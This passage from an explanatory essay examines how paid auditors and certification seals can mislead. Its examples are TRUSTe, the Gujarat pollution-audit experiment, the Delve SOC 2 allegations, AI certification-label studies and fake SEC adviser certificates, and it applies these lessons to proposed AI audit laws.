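Companies can also seek voluntary certificates. Benjamin Edelman studied an earlier market for these in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. Websites could pay an organisation called TRUSTe to review their privacy practices and then display its seal. Edelman checked sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. By those ratings, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

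The seal was therefore a bad sign. In terms of odds, meaning the number of untrustworthy sites for each trustworthy one, the comparison is

$$\frac{0.054/0.946}{0.025/0.975} \approx 2.2$$

A visitor who thought there was a 10% chance that an unfamiliar shop was dishonest should have raised that to about 20% on seeing the seal.

Economists call the cause adverse selection. A famous shop gains little from a seal, while a shop with something to hide may gain a lot, so dishonest sites are keener to apply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 10,000 sites are dishonest, and that 10% of the dishonest sites and 5% of the honest ones apply, giving 30 dishonest applicants and 485 honest ones. If the organisation accepts everyone, 5.8% of the sites with a seal are dishonest, compared with 3% of all sites. If it rejects half of the dishonest applicants, 15 of the remaining 500 are dishonest,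 the same 3% as among all sites, so visitors learn nothing from the seal. In this example, the seal is a reason to trust a site only if the organisation rejects more than half of the dishonest applicants.

TRUSTe reviewed privacy policies and SiteAdvisor tested other things, so a site could deserve the seal and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Few visitors probably noticed this distinction. Sites that do more business online might have had more chances to fail, but the difference between sites with and without the seal remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy. Extended validation certificates, which involved real checks on the company, were rarer on phishing sites than on honest ones.

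In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly review of certified companies more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe settled the case.

Compulsory audits remove part of this problem, because every large developer has to undergo one. Another part remains if developers pick their own auditors, because a company with a serious weakness has more reason to look for a lenient auditor than a company with nothing to hide.

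### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies pick their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

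About half the plants still chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the auditors' measurements at some of these plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. Independent measurements in both groups showed how accurate the audit reports were.

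Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The true figure was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, the chance that a plant with a clean report was breaking the limit was

$$\frac{0.59 - 0.07}{1 - 0.07} \approx 0.56$$

A clean report should have lowered a neighbor's estimate of the chance that a plant exceeded the pollution limit only from 59% to 56%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose figures that would pass without looking too good.

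Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful under the new one. They knew how to measure soot, so whether they reported it accurately depended on who hired them.

The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved less.

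None of the four American schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund. Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all forbid payment that depends on the result, but the main incentive remains, because an auditor on a fixed fee still wants to be hired again next year. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI whom Hashim quotes, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

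The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, is more hopeful about competition. It expects licensed evaluators to attract former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans, each of whom would build a track record. Bullock's complaint is about unlicensed evaluators, so the two sides are partly discussing different markets. Competition improves a service when the buyer wants it to be good. A developer may want a strict audit if insurers or large customers will reward it for passing one, but the factories in Gujarat evidently did not want one. Licensing evaluators would not by itself change what the buyer wants.

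The Gujarat reforms would be harder to copy for AI. A second team can measure the soot from a chimney a few days after the first and expect a similar number, but no instrument can measure whether a company's safety culture is adequate. There may also be too few qualified auditors to assign at random among six companies that guard their secrets from each other. Repeat checks would still work for narrower facts, such as whether the company ran a promised test, and an attested score could settle some of those. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings. If the department did so at random, evaluators would have to write every report knowing that someone might repeat the work.

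### Compliance reports from a startup

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well the seller protects data. The startup Delve sells a platform that automates much of the paperwork. In March 2026 an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them, which "certification mills" then approved (*Delve*, 2026). According to DeepDelver, the supposedly American auditors were Indian firms operating through empty US companies.

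The main evidence is a set of 494 leaked reports. Development Corporate repeats the finding that 99.8% of them contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors. Cyber Matters adds that none of the 259 reports covering a period of time recorded any security incidents, which it considers extremely unlikely.

How surprising it would be for all 259 companies' reports to record no incident depends on how often such reports normally record one. If the chance is 5% for each company, the probability that all 259 would have none is about 1 in 590,000. If it is 1%, the probability is about 7%, which is unremarkable. The repeated errors prove that somebody copied text, but auditors use templates for honest reports too. The allegation that the reports contained conclusions before clients had described their companies is more serious, because using a template does not justify a conclusion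 about a company that nobody has examined.

Delve denies the accusations. According to Privaxi's *"SOC 2 in Two Weeks" Sounded Great — Until the Evidence Wasn't Real*, Delve replied that it provides a platform and that independent, accredited auditors issue the reports. Delve also said that the automatically written documents were starting points for customers to adapt. The accusations are well documented, but fraud has not been established, and Privaxi, itself a vendor, calls the dispute unresolved.

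Even if the accusation is true, every signature on those reports could be genuine. A customer who asked a Delve client for proof of security would have received a real document from a real firm. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on the certificates may be legally liable. Their own clients could reasonably ask why they hadn't looked more closely.

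KPMG points out that audit firms that get customers through a software provider have a conflict of interest even when everyone is honest, because they have a reason not to upset the provider. KPMG has a stake in this argument, since it sells audits and competes with cheaper firms, but the argument is the same as the one about Gujarat, with the software provider in place of the factory.

### Certification labels for AI

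Few customers will read an audit report, so some researchers have tested whether a simple label would work instead. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about hypothetical high-stakes and low-stakes uses of AI. A label made people trust the AI more and feel more willing to use it, and the effect was larger for high-stakes uses.

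In the interviews, people said a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but it did less for worries about whether the AI would give correct answers. That seems sensible, since an auditor can more easily check whether a company follows a rule about storing data than predict a system's mistakes.

Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found a weaker effect in *In Seal We Trust?*, a later preregistered online experiment. Seals did not generally increase trust in an AI system, but they did among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The two studies used different labels and scenarios, so they don't directly contradict each other. The second result fits Levy's view that people extend trust from sources they already rely on. It also suggests that a new auditing body, however good its work, will struggle to reassure anyone until it has a reputation.

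Neither study measured calibrated trust, because neither compared systems that deserved the label with systems that had received it by mistake. Higher trust in sites with TRUSTe's seal would have been a bad outcome.

### What an outsider can judge

Only specialists can judge most of what is in an AI audit, such as whether the auditor had enough access, whether her tests would have found a dangerous ability, and whether "substantially complied" hides a serious lapse. Goldman advised novices to look at experts' interests and track records instead, and laypeople can find out several things of this kind about auditors.

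| Question | Where to look | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor? | The statement on conflicts of interest in the report | A fixed fee can hide the hope of being hired again |
| Who chose the auditor? | The law, or the company's announcement | A list of approved auditors may contain lenient ones |
| Has the auditor ever published bad news? | Its earlier reports | Small criticisms can distract from a large omission |
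| Who is liable if the auditor is wrong? | The law | The right to sue is worth little if the case is almost impossible to prove |

Published bad news is probably the most useful of these. Suppose a strict auditor finds a serious fault in 40% of its audits and a lenient one in 5%. The chance of ten reports in a row without a serious fault is about 0.6% for the strict auditor and 60% for the lenient one. A non-expert who counts ten such reports from an auditor therefore has strong evidence that it is lenient, unless its clients are unusually good.

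Waiting for disasters is much less informative. Suppose a strict auditor's clients each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a lenient auditor's clients each have a 3% chance. If each auditor has five clients, the strict one has a 78% chance of a clean record after five years, and the lenient one has a 47% chance. Someone who initially thought an auditor was equally likely to be strict or lenient should, after five clean years, believe there is a 62% chance that it is strict. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that track records will sort good evaluators from bad ones, but this will be difficult unless those records include published findings as well as accidents.

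The Illinois law gives individuals no right to sue under it, although the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed evaluator from nearly all claims over a catastrophe. Only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, would have a claim, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

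One argument for this protection is that a small firm could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, and might refuse the work if it could be sued for one. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a good reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness. Officials who receive 200 warnings in each report may disregard them as readily as people once disregarded certificate errors.

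A dishonest firm can fake most of the signs in the table. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, charged 38 entities with posing as legitimate advisers. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) alleges that they gave addresses in Colorado where they had no presence. They also named one of two accounting firms as their funds' auditor, and neither firm appears in any public register of accountants. Some of their websites displayed a fake certificate of SEC registration.

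According to an SEC investor alert, the fake certificates carried genuine file numbers. The entities had received the numbers by filing a real form for a type of adviser whose abilities the SEC does not review. A careful investor who looked up a number on the government's website would have found a matching entry, which showed only that somebody had filed a form. The investor could easily have taken it as confirmation that somebody had checked the firm.

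Checking a register of accountants for the auditor would have exposed the deception, but few people know such registers exist. The alert gives easier rules. Advisers of this type are not allowed to advise individuals, so an investor should distrust any who approach her. The SEC also doesn't issue certificates to advisers, so she can reject any such certificate without examining it. A regulator of AI audits could copy this by publishing every report on its own website, naming who chose and paid the auditor, and telling the public that it never issues badges.
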